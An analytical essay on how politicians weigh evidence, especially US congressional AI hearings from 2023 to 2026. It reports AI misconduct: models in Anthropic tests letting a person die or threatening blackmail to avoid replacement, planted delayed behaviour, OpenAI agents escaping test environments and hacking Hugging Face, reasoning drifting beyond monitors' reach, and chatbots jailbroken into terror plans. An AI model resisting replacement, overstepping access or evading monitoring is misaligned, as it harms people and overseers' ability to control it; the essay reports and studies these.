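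Presentation made some difference, as people responded more sensibly to a study's precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Training may also help. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) randomly assigned 150 local politicians from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to a two-hour course on either using evidence in policy or citizens' assemblies. The politicians signed up without knowing which course they would get. The evidence course improved their statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence, though political pressures still affected how they used it. The study's registry entry gives no effect sizes, and it dates from July 2026, a year and a half after the fieldwork ended, so it doesn't show whether the researchers chose their outcome measures in advance.

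### Evidence that contradicts an official's politics

In November 2014, researchers in Denmark tested how city councillors read evidence on a subject that divides politicians there, whether public bodies or private companies should run public services. They emailed all 2,445 of the country's councillors, and 954 answered. In one experiment, the councillors saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools and had to pick the better performer. The councillors knew the figures were fictitious, but there was one correct answer, because 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other.

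When the schools were called A and B, roughly three quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures with the labels "public" and "private", and they were far more likely to answer correctly when the better school suited their ideology. Across this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, an estimated 84% to 98% of the councillors whom the figures suited best answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whom they suited least. Some may have drawn on their own experience of public and private schools, but the question asked them to judge from the figures alone. Ordinary Danes who later took the same tests performed about the same.

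A third experiment varied the amount of evidence. When the figures favoured the private provider, the gap between its strongest supporters and opponents was 28 percentage points with one set of figures and 50 with five. Most of the increase came from councillors who liked the correct answer and found it more often when given more evidence. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but not by a statistically significant amount. There was no sign that more evidence helped opponents read the figures correctly, though the results don't establish that it made them worse at it.

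Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* summarises a more encouraging experiment, with 232 American local officials. Each official saw strong or weak evidence about two of four policies: rent control, cash assistance, stand-your-ground laws and focused-deterrence policing. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Conservatives were harder to convince about cash assistance, but on two of the policies ideology had little effect on how officials judged the evidence.

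The Danish researchers tested whether politicians could read a table, while the American ones asked which policies officials liked, so the two results do not really conflict. An official may support rent control more after reading about several large studies and remember none of them a week later. The strong and weak evidence also differed in the prestige of the source as well as in quality, which may account for part of the effect. For cash assistance, the weak version cited a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama, while the strong version drew on scholarly reviews.

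### What carries over to AI

Officials probably neglect confidence intervals in AI evaluations much as they did in these experiments. An official who remembers METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, but not how wide the interval around it was, has kept the least reliable part of the finding. Vivalt and Coville's result suggests it would be better to tell that official how few of the longest tasks METR had timed people on. A small number of tasks is easier to grasp than an interval on a logarithmic scale.

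The preference for good news is harder to apply to AI, because officials disagree about what counts as good news. A more capable model may please a minister who wants economic growth and alarm one responsible for the police. If both give too much weight to the news they hope for, they could disagree more after reading the same evaluation.

Motivated reasoning will probably grow as AI becomes a party issue. In 2021 the Schiffs found that warnings about ethical harm engaged both parties equally, roughly as one would expect before politicians have taken sides. The Danish councillors, who had argued about private provision for years, misread figures that had only one correct interpretation. Evidence about frontier AI is seldom that clear, so readers have more room to choose the convenient interpretation. Vivid cases, including live demonstrations of models to members of Congress, may overcome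 some of this resistance, but like the story of Robert Williams, they show that something can happen, not how often it does.

The biggest difference is that evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. A reminder letter works about as well two years after the trial as it did before, so when Hjort and colleagues found that mayors' beliefs about the letters had lasted 15 months or more, they could reasonably treat that as a success. An official who perfectly remembered a briefing on AI time horizons for 15 months would have badly outdated information.

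The updating formula has to change for a quantity that moves. Each study should make an official more certain when the truth is fixed, but when it moves, uncertainty should grow again between studies, and the estimate should rise with the trend even without new evidence. Suppose an official's estimate of the frontier time horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the official's forecast of its rise over the next six months has a standard deviation of one doubling. Over those six months, the variance of the old belief grows from 0.25 to 1.25. A new measurement with a standard error of half a doubling should therefore get a weight of 83%, compared with 50% if the frontier had stood still. The people Vivalt and Coville tested were already overconfident about an effect that did not change. The same overconfidence about AI would do more harm, because it would give the newest measurement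 too little weight.

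## US congressional hearings, 2023 and 2024

Hearings show legislators discussing AI publicly for hours in front of people who can correct them. Unlike most of the experiments, they show officials reacting to evidence about AI itself. In 2023 and 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of A.I." Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired them, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. Senators also met company leaders behind closed doors at the AI Insight Forums, and a House task force published a report in December 2024, but only the hearings let outsiders watch individual members respond to a witness.

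### How to read a hearing

Members of Congress often ask questions in hearings for reasons other than to get information. They usually bring prepared questions, have a few minutes each, and know that they are on camera. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) collects transcripts of 16,130 congressional hearings from 2003 to 2022 and describes many of the questions as rhetorical, adversarial or performative. It gives the example of a member who accuses an agency by asking whether it isn't true that the agency failed to act.

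Models trained to predict a questioner's party from the wording were right 59% of the time, about eight points better than always naming the larger party. Their accuracy was little better than chance in some committees and above 70% in others. So the questions do reflect partisanship, but usually only weakly. The data end before the AI hearings, and members can also ask nonpartisan questions for show.

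Opening statements are the weakest evidence of what a member knows. The official transcript of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), begins with a recording that sounded like Senator Blumenthal. ChatGPT had written the words, and software trained on his floor speeches had cloned his voice. The recording made sensible points about bias and transparency, but it does not show what Blumenthal knew about either.

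A member's response to a witness's answer is more informative. A senator who notices that a witness has dodged a question, and can rephrase it, must understand the question at least that well. When a witness corrects a senator, the correction reveals a mistaken belief, and the senator's next question often shows whether that belief has changed. This method misses some errors because witnesses who want something from a committee have good reason not to correct a senator.

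### May 2023: a mistake about extinction

The hearing on 16 May 2023 took place less than six months after ChatGPT's release. The witnesses were Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI.

Chris Coons of Delaware gave the clearest sign of technical knowledge. He correctly described two ways to stop a model producing harmful content. In one, people label harmful examples and developers train the model to avoid them. The other is constitutional AI, in which developers give the model written principles to follow. Coons asked whether the second would work better. Altman instead explained at length why OpenAI releases its models in stages, so Coons interrupted and repeated the question. Altman then agreed that giving models values at the start was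 important, and said that training on human feedback was another way to do it.

Mazie Hirono of Hawaii did not know which AI program her staff had been using, but she argued well. She asked what a licensing system for AI would look like, and Altman began by suggesting that AI-generated images should carry a label. Hirono pointed out that labels don't require a licensing system. Altman agreed and said he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems. Hirono then questioned IBM's proposal to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She raised a central difficulty with general-purpose models, which is that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and asked how a regulator would separate the uses.

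Blumenthal made the most serious mistake. He quoted Altman's earlier written statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman answered at length about jobs and did not correct him. Marcus did, saying that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he still did not mention extinction.

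Hawley made a smaller error when he said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, told him that it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and that some 27,000 people had signed. The letter was public, so this counts as a mistake, but Hawley described the moratorium correctly in his next question. Under further questioning from Hawley, Marcus said that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally".

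Earlier in the hearing, Hawley had accurately summarised a month-old paper by researchers at MIT and Google. The paper found that a language model adapted to the news a group reads could predict the group's survey answers. Hawley worried that campaigns would use such predictions to manipulate voters. Predicting an opinion is different from changing it, though, and Marcus directed him to separate, unreviewed research on whether chatbots change people's views.

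John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI. When Montgomery called for transparency and governance, Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency, who would govern, and under which rules. The other two witnesses answered his demand for plain English with specific proposals, including a safety review before wide release (Marcus) and tests of whether a model can copy itself (Altman). Kennedy also asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman declined but offered to recommend people who were, and Kennedy replied "Okay". Basic questions can be very productive, but a member who has to ask the regulated company to suggest regulators is in a weak position.

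That morning, Blumenthal expected that in a decade people would look back on GPT-4 as they do on the first mobile phones. Marcus expected this to take 20 years, and thought people would then remark on how badly the old systems planned. Progress has been faster than either expected. The time horizons that METR measured rose from minutes for GPT-4 to many hours by early 2026, and tasks of that length are hard to complete without some planning.

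Marcus also suggested that AGI might be 50 years away. Nobody can check that yet, but it is well beyond the median dates forecasters gave in 2026. He said AI that substantially improves itself could come in two years or 20, a range so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong. His worry about computer security has held up better. He was frightened by what systems like Auto-GPT, an early program that let a model act on the internet and write code, might do to it, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not begin within six months, which is consistent with the model's release in August 2025.

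### July 2023: dated forecasts

Ten weeks later the subcommittee heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two senior researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. By then Blumenthal was treating extinction and job losses as separate dangers. In the transcript, also published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) series, he attributes the speed of progress to the number of chips, their speed and better algorithms, a fair short account. Staff may deserve some of the credit, since all this came in his opening statement. But he soon quoted an anecdote from Russell's written testimony about a physicist who dismissed atomic energy in 1933, so he had evidently read at least some of what the witnesses sent.

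Blumenthal was less careful with the witnesses' dates. He said that "a number of" them had put the worst biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. In the spoken statements, only Amodei gave such a date, saying that extrapolating to the systems of two to three years later suggested a "substantial risk" that AI could supply the missing steps in making biological weapons. Blumenthal left out the later end of that range and described a risk as something that would happen.

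Blumenthal's best follow-up led Bengio to propose a policy on open-weight models. Bengio had warned that anyone could cheaply retrain a published model to act as an internet troll, and said he didn't know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited him to try, he recommended that governments stop companies from releasing more large models with open weights, which was feasible because very few companies could build them.

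Hawley asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei could not remember exactly and guessed a low double-digit percentage. Hawley then read out press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10%. He had prepared well on the ownership and power of large companies, a subject senators have long experience with, but the exchange is not evidence of what he knew about the models.

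Amodei's forecast period ended in July 2026. By then, Hong's trial had found no clear benefit for beginners, while Anthropic had warned that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers. The danger has grown in the direction Amodei described, but he warned of AI "enabling many more actors" to carry out large-scale attacks, and the public evidence does not establish that. Anthropic, Amodei's company, produced much of the evidence on both sides of this comparison.

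Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or centuries to "a few years or decades". He worried that it could take only five years, a forecast that can't be checked until 2028. Russell proposed requiring developers to build in a kill switch, which must be activated if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. Three years later, a system met the first condition, breaking into other computers, in an incident at Hugging Face.

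### Who shaped the senators' assumptions

The sixth hearing, in September 2024, was called "Insiders' Perspectives". Its four witnesses were William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member; and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser in California. None spoke for a company that builds frontier models, unlike Altman and Amodei, the most prominent witnesses at the first two hearings.

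The difference matters if witnesses shape what senators believe. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) argues that they did, and that most of this influence came from the technology industry. Leach analysed all six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, then sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and wrote memos on which understandings of AI the speakers shared.

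Three assumptions came up frequently: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI serves American values. According to Leach, industry witnesses introduced these assumptions and senators adopted them, often without the original qualifications, so present harms received too little attention. For example, Altman said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

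The May transcript contains some further support. In her opening statement, Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", IBM's phrase for regulating uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the chairman of the full committee, soon used the phrase himself. Leach also notes that Russell valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, about 222 times the American stock market, without explaining the figure's source to the hearing.

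Whether industry dominated the witness list depends on how one counts. Leach writes in the abstract that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and later gives the proportion as ten of sixteen, although the appendix lists 21 people. Only eight of them have "tech industry" as their sole label, and three of those eight ran small firms and testified about deepfakes. Counting everyone with a present or past industry connection gives 13, but that group includes Marcus and Bengio, who came to warn the committee. Industry was the largest single group, which is a weaker claim than Leach's.

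The order of events also weakens the argument. To show that senators took up the idea of inevitability, Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Cory Booker of New Jersey using the same image. But Booker said it at the first hearing, and the executive testified at the third. Durbin's praise for AI's "enormous" potential, another of Leach's examples, comes from his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken. Blumenthal and Booker both mentioned private conversations with Altman, so senators may have picked up such ideas from the industry outside the hearings, but the hearings can't establish that.

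Leach quotes Booker as saying that now is the best time to be alive because of technology, and treats this as evidence that Booker thinks technical progress necessarily brings social progress, but Booker immediately added that what really concerned him was the destructiveness of recent technologies. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that limited the companies' power. Yet Altman had agreed with Lindsey Graham of South Carolina that a new agency should be able to revoke a developer's licence, and Blumenthal supported licensing in July.

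The study reports no count of how often each theme occurred and mentions no second coder, so a reader cannot tell how typical the quotations are. Leach set out to find dominant assumptions that served industry, which made the coding more likely to find them.

A more basic problem is Leach's premise that AI models do not learn but copy their training material. If that were true, a senator who hoped that AI would help to discover drugs would be misunderstanding the technology. But whether models can go beyond their training data is an empirical question. Marcus, who is not an AI enthusiast, told the senators that the biggest scientific challenge was to find out what models memorise and "what new things" they do. Reinforcement learning can also reward answers that resemble nothing a person wrote. Leach can fairly say that the senators' hopes were unproven, but not that they were misunderstandings,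 because the question is disputed.

In May, Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons and Booker all said that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not fail again with AI. This assumption came from the senators themselves, and they repeated it more insistently than any other. Altman told them that AI was not social media and needed a different response. Marcus made the related point that producing content is different from passing it on, but Graham brushed the distinction aside to ask about liability. Regret over social media gave the senators a reason to act early, but it also led them to spend much of the hearing on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

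### Were the hearings well informed?

Others judged the hearings much more favourably than Leach did. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended witnesses and senators for a "substantive discussion" of existential risks. The group wanted Congress to act on those risks, so it was bound to welcome a hearing that took them seriously.

Still, the senators arguably did well for a first encounter with a new technology. Several had tried the products, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had run a useful test. Her staff told ChatGPT about long lines at a polling station in Bloomington and asked for a tweet telling voters where to go. The program gave 1234 Elm Street, an address it had made up. Blumenthal also understood the problem of verification. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise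 "you guys will run circles around them".

Some senators had already dealt with AI, so "first encounter" is not quite accurate. Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, counts the July hearing as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. Blumenthal, who had more practice than most of his colleagues, also said in May that the Armed Services Committee had received many classified briefings on the subject.

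The favourable reading is also based on very few senators. Thirteen attended in May, four of them from outside the subcommittee. The transcript lists only five in July, when the witnesses gave their most specific warnings, though many members were flying back to Washington that day. Senators who choose to attend a hearing on AI probably know more about it than those who don't, so even a very good hearing is poor evidence about the senators who weren't there.

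## US congressional hearings and statements, 2025 and 2026

The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on AI in May 2025 focused mainly on competition with China and light regulation. On 25 June, a House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Several members at that hearing also asked about automated AI research, superintelligence and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

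### June 2025: loss of control enters the China debate

The witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records questions from 14 members. Five raised superintelligence, loss of control, or AI models that deceive or blackmail people. One of them, Ritchie Torres of New York, treated superintelligence only as a prize, saying that the first country to build it would probably be the superpower of the century. The other nine members asked mostly about chips, energy, jobs and China.

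Nathaniel Moran of Texas gave the most detailed explanation of how the technology works. He said programmers no longer write each rule an AI system follows, because the system "effectively writes the rules" itself. This is a fair lay account of machine learning. He added that AI would soon do its own research and development, sometimes in ways people can't control, and asked how America could harness this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark warned against letting a model that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" design its own successor.

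Moran then asked Beall what red line China must not cross. Beall said it was the point at which an AI system can build its own successors, where "the danger starts". Moran replied "I absolutely agree" and repeated that America had to win the race. But Beall had said earlier that the race to superintelligence was "humanity against time", so he saw a danger whichever country got there. Moran understood what automated AI research was, and still saw it mainly as something to deny to China.

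Dusty Johnson of South Dakota made a similar change to Beall's testimony. Beall had said that America could face a crisis if "any Nation", particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence. Johnson told him, "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis." Johnson may have been thinking of the commercial race, which Beall also described and did want America to win, but his version left out Beall's warning that superintelligence could cause a crisis whichever country developed it. Beall did not correct him.

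Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, combined two dangers in one speech. He played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight an AI army that has escaped their control, then said that China's AGI would inevitably try to surveil and suppress Americans. An AI that escapes human control is a different problem from one that obeys Beijing, and export controls help with it only indirectly. Krishnamoorthi's proposal addressed both problems, since he wanted no AI, American or Chinese, released until it was known to be safe. He had also followed the research closely enough to question Clark about an Anthropic experiment from the week before, in which a model let a person die to avoid being replaced. Clark confirmed the result but stressed that the test was extreme.

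Neal Dunn of Florida said he was no expert and seemed unsure whether the model he had read about was ChatGPT or Claude, but he asked good questions. In another Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company, was given information that a new system would replace it, and in some runs threatened to expose an executive's affair. Dunn asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it openly. This did not fully answer the question, since publishing a failure does not fix it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said developers can plant such behaviour. He said one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single model for it, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

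Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that everyone would have to deal with. Of the questions asked, hers fitted the idea of a race with China least well. Her time ran out, so she asked for written answers and nobody discussed the question.

The members asked less about dates. Clark said that it could be possible to build AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027, and no one asked him what evidence he had. After Clark said that transformative technology would arrive at the end of 2026, Darin LaHood of Illinois thanked him and yielded the floor. Ro Khanna of California asked when the government would need standard tests for such systems, and Clark said ideally within a year. Clark also told Tokuda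 that Congress should be ready to discuss AI's effects on society in three or four years, although he expected the technology in 18 months. No one asked him to explain the difference.

By contrast, members had plenty of detail about chips. Torres asked whether the original export controls had a fatal flaw, because he had heard that the chips China could still buy had more memory bandwidth than the best American ones. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data to its processors, and it often limits how fast a large model runs. Clark replied that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff, which may well be true but did not answer the question.

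### April and June 2026: fear of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected customers. AP reported that many members of a House Oversight subcommittee brought it up at a roundtable that month. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

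Crane's question required no technical knowledge, and most of the other questions at the roundtable were about topics each member already cared about. One member asked about sexual deepfakes, another about energy use, and Eric Burlison of Missouri asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. John McGuire of Virginia worried that a model might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. McGuire and Crane would probably disagree about most AI policy, but both worried about a system that doesn't do what its users want. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set common-sense rules in time. He was criticizing his own institution, though he risked little by doing so as a member of the minority.

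*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript of the House Homeland Security subcommittee's hearing on 4 June, including the follow-up questions that a news report of a roundtable leaves out in favor of striking remarks. The chairman, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, explained that a foreign developer could copy an American model's abilities, strip out the safeguards and release the result to anyone. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. No senator had gone into that kind of detail about China's models in May 2023, although Ogles was reading a prepared statement.

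Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, showed more of his own understanding. He said the country had been lucky that Anthropic warned the government and large companies about Mythos, and asked whether reviews of new models should be mandatory. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, preferred voluntary reviews and wide access for defenders. Magaziner asked what would stop a developer from selling such a model to the highest bidder. Cable replied that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind, so attackers could already get similar abilities. That didn't satisfy Magaziner. He said some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him privately that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities they hadn't known about, which suggested to him that even a short head start was valuable.

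Outsiders can't check what the banks told Magaziner. Cable also had a point, because reviewing American models gains little time if free ones catch up within months. But Magaziner noticed that Cable hadn't answered him and brought in evidence from outside the hearing, and few members had done either in the earlier hearings.

Delia Ramirez of Illinois asked who would be legally responsible if an autonomous AI system guarding a city's water supply wrongly shut the supply down. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said he did not know. She then asked what recourse the people harmed would have. He was not sure of that either, and she said she had figured as much.

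That was about as close as the members came to discussing AI acting on its own. For most of the hearing they discussed hostile states and criminals who use AI, Chinese open-weight models, and surveillance by the American government. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no human attacker directing them. The omission is understandable, because the hearing was about cybersecurity and nobody had predicted that incident, but members of another House committee had asked about uncontrolled AI a year earlier. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, told the subcommittee that the newest models' abilities to find and exploit software flaws matched forecasts more than a year old and "should not have come as a surprise".

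### September 2026: the hearing on rogue agents

Concern spread quickly after the break-in. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 11 August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters asking the two companies how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Little more than a year earlier, Clark had assured Dunn that he need not worry because the companies studied such behaviour.

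On 30 September a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI". Josh Hawley, who chaired it, said that Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Ruben Gallego of Arizona prompted the best technical exchange (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch bad behaviour. Gallego asked how long it would be until AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, replied, "Minus 12 months." He explained that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and that they had no reliable way to monitor such systems.

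Gallego may have learned why this mattered only that day. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo told the senators that the period when people could follow models' thoughts by reading them seemed to be ending. He also put the chance at 50% that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. But Gallego understood the warning well enough to turn it into a precise question within an hour or two.

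Gallego also challenged the argument that had dominated the hearings of 2025. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters of Michigan said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that a government which restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents "go crazy" in its own economy. Mahnken had told the House committee in 2025 that he suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation about AI's risks, and no member had questioned this. Gallego was only inferring from how China treats other technologies, and Tokuda had already said that Beijing might want control but fail to keep it. Still, Gallego made progress by treating China's behaviour as a question that needed evidence.

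Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, was concerned that policymakers did not know how many such incidents had occurred, because companies might never report them. Kokotajlo supported this concern, testifying that METR had investigated only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had spent just six days on site.

Hawley concentrated on liability, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that criminal law usually depends on human intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent acts by itself. He urged them to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for serious harm even if nobody proves it was careless. As in 2023, Hawley was dealing with a subject he already knew, and his proposal depends little on the details of how AI models work. That may not be a weakness, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, so it wouldn't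 resolve Kokotajlo's worry about damage that nobody could repair.

Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Richard Blumenthal, the most experienced of these senators on AI, attacked the companies' recent "morally binding" pledge to the White House. He pointed out that companies could stop being morally bound. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

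### Congressional leaders and the September warnings

Earlier that month, the warnings had reached every leader in Congress. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Dario Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. The positions below come mainly from an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

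| Leader | What he wanted | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer, Senate Democratic leader | A classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, China's access to chips and AI cyberattacks | "If Trump does not act, Congress must" |
| Mike Johnson, Republican Speaker of the House | No emergency legislation; talks between Congress and AI executives | Hasty regulation would lose the race to China |
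| Hakeem Jeffries, House Democratic leader | AI as a priority for his party | Lawmakers had to "act urgently" |
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in developing advanced AI | Human beings "must retain control of this planet" (in December) |

None of the four disputed that the incidents had happened. Johnson didn't claim that AI was safe, only that rushing to regulate it would be worse. Nobody can yet tell whether he is right. Sanders had heard the same warnings and wanted to stop the development that Johnson wanted to protect. The disagreement did not simply follow party lines. Republican Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress on AI, against Johnson's wishes. Democrat Mark Warner of Virginia argued that America could make AI safer without losing to China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen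 AI safety* (2026).

The leaders also differed in whom they wanted to hear from. Schumer asked for classified information from the government. Johnson wanted a "partnership" with the companies (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton and Tegmark are prominent critics of the race to build more powerful AI, and Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Members who rely on such different advisers could all become better informed yet agree less. Even the companies would have given Johnson conflicting advice, since OpenAI supported the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on a bill while Anthropic was sceptical.

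Electoral motives probably explain part of the contrast. The House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign. Sanders and Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would punish work on superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and noted that voters across the country had liked policies against it, according to Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026). He also said that "the creators of artificial intelligence" see a significant chance that it will eliminate humanity. Some of them do, including Hinton, but others think the idea is far-fetched, and Sanders' wording obscures that disagreement.

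### Scoring every member of Congress

Hearings and leaders' statements cover only a small part of Congress, which has 535 voting members. One independent analyst tried to cover every member for a few hundred dollars. The analyst used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI, then used GPT-4o to score the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about risks to humanity's survival, and how much they focused on China. The analyst concluded that about 20 members, or 4%, took AGI seriously, with no clear difference between the parties. The members most worried about human survival were mostly Democrats. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members (28%).

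The individual entries show how rough the scores are. Burlison is listed as taking AGI seriously because he said AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, but many people who have never heard of AGI would agree with that. Dan Crenshaw of Texas is listed because of a podcast he recorded in 2023. The list omits Dunn, who asked about blackmail and hidden behaviour, and Torres, who called for a Manhattan Project to win the race to superintelligence.

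Tokuda and Krishnamoorthi qualify because of what they said at the hearing of 25 June 2025. The analyst acknowledges that the evidence for Tokuda is very limited. The scores therefore partly reflect who sat on the committee and had five minutes to speak, and they do not independently confirm what the hearing showed.

The analyst checked the quotations in the write-up, found few errors, and spot-checked some of the scores. No group of people scored the same members independently, so the error rate is unknown. A different prompt or scoring model might well have produced a different list. The exercise also seems to predate the summer of 2026, when many more members began talking about AI agents. It supports the modest claim that few members had said anything detailed about AGI in public, but the figure of 20 could easily be off by half.

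It is even weaker evidence of what the 151 silent members know about AI. A member may be silent because the subject belongs to another committee, because the leadership prefers it, or because voters ask about other issues, such as hospitals. Members also can't repeat what they hear in classified briefings. Some of the silent members surely know very little about AI, but a search of their websites can't distinguish them from colleagues who read technical papers but don't discuss AI publicly.

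A few members have technical backgrounds, which are better evidence of understanding than a quotation. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, first programmed neural networks in the 1990s, and has compared the evolution of AI with that of living things, which often evolve to deceive. Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's course in machine learning in his seventies. All three worry about AI's dangers. Three people are too few to show that knowledge produces worry, and concern about AI may have led Beyer to enroll in the course.

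### Wider concern, and a little more depth

Concern about uncontrolled AI clearly spread. In May 2023 Blumenthal took a warning about human extinction to be about jobs; by September 2026 a Senate subcommittee was holding a whole hearing on agents that nobody controls. Technical understanding spread much less. Dunn, Tokuda, Magaziner and Gallego, none of whom had been prominent in the 2023 hearings, asked questions in 2025 and 2026 that required them to follow a technical argument. Together with Blumenthal, Lieu, Foster and a few others, perhaps one or two dozen members have shown this kind of understanding. The 51 signatures on the August letters don't add to that count, because a member can sign a letter without knowing what an agent is. The true number may be higher, since most members have never had to ask or answer a technical question in public.

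The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes a running list of the investigations that members say they plan. The entries for 30 November and 1 December concern Google's treatment of schools and how Nvidia's chips reached China.

Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, promises an early hearing on AI's risks. She had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to test four popular chatbots, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Investigators got all four to produce a plan for a terrorist attack in under 12 hours. GAO noted that the details were not novel, though the chatbots did in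 hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Hassan now has evidence from outside the companies, which few members had in 2023. But it concerns people misusing AI, the danger members already understood best, and does not help them judge whether an agent will stay under control.

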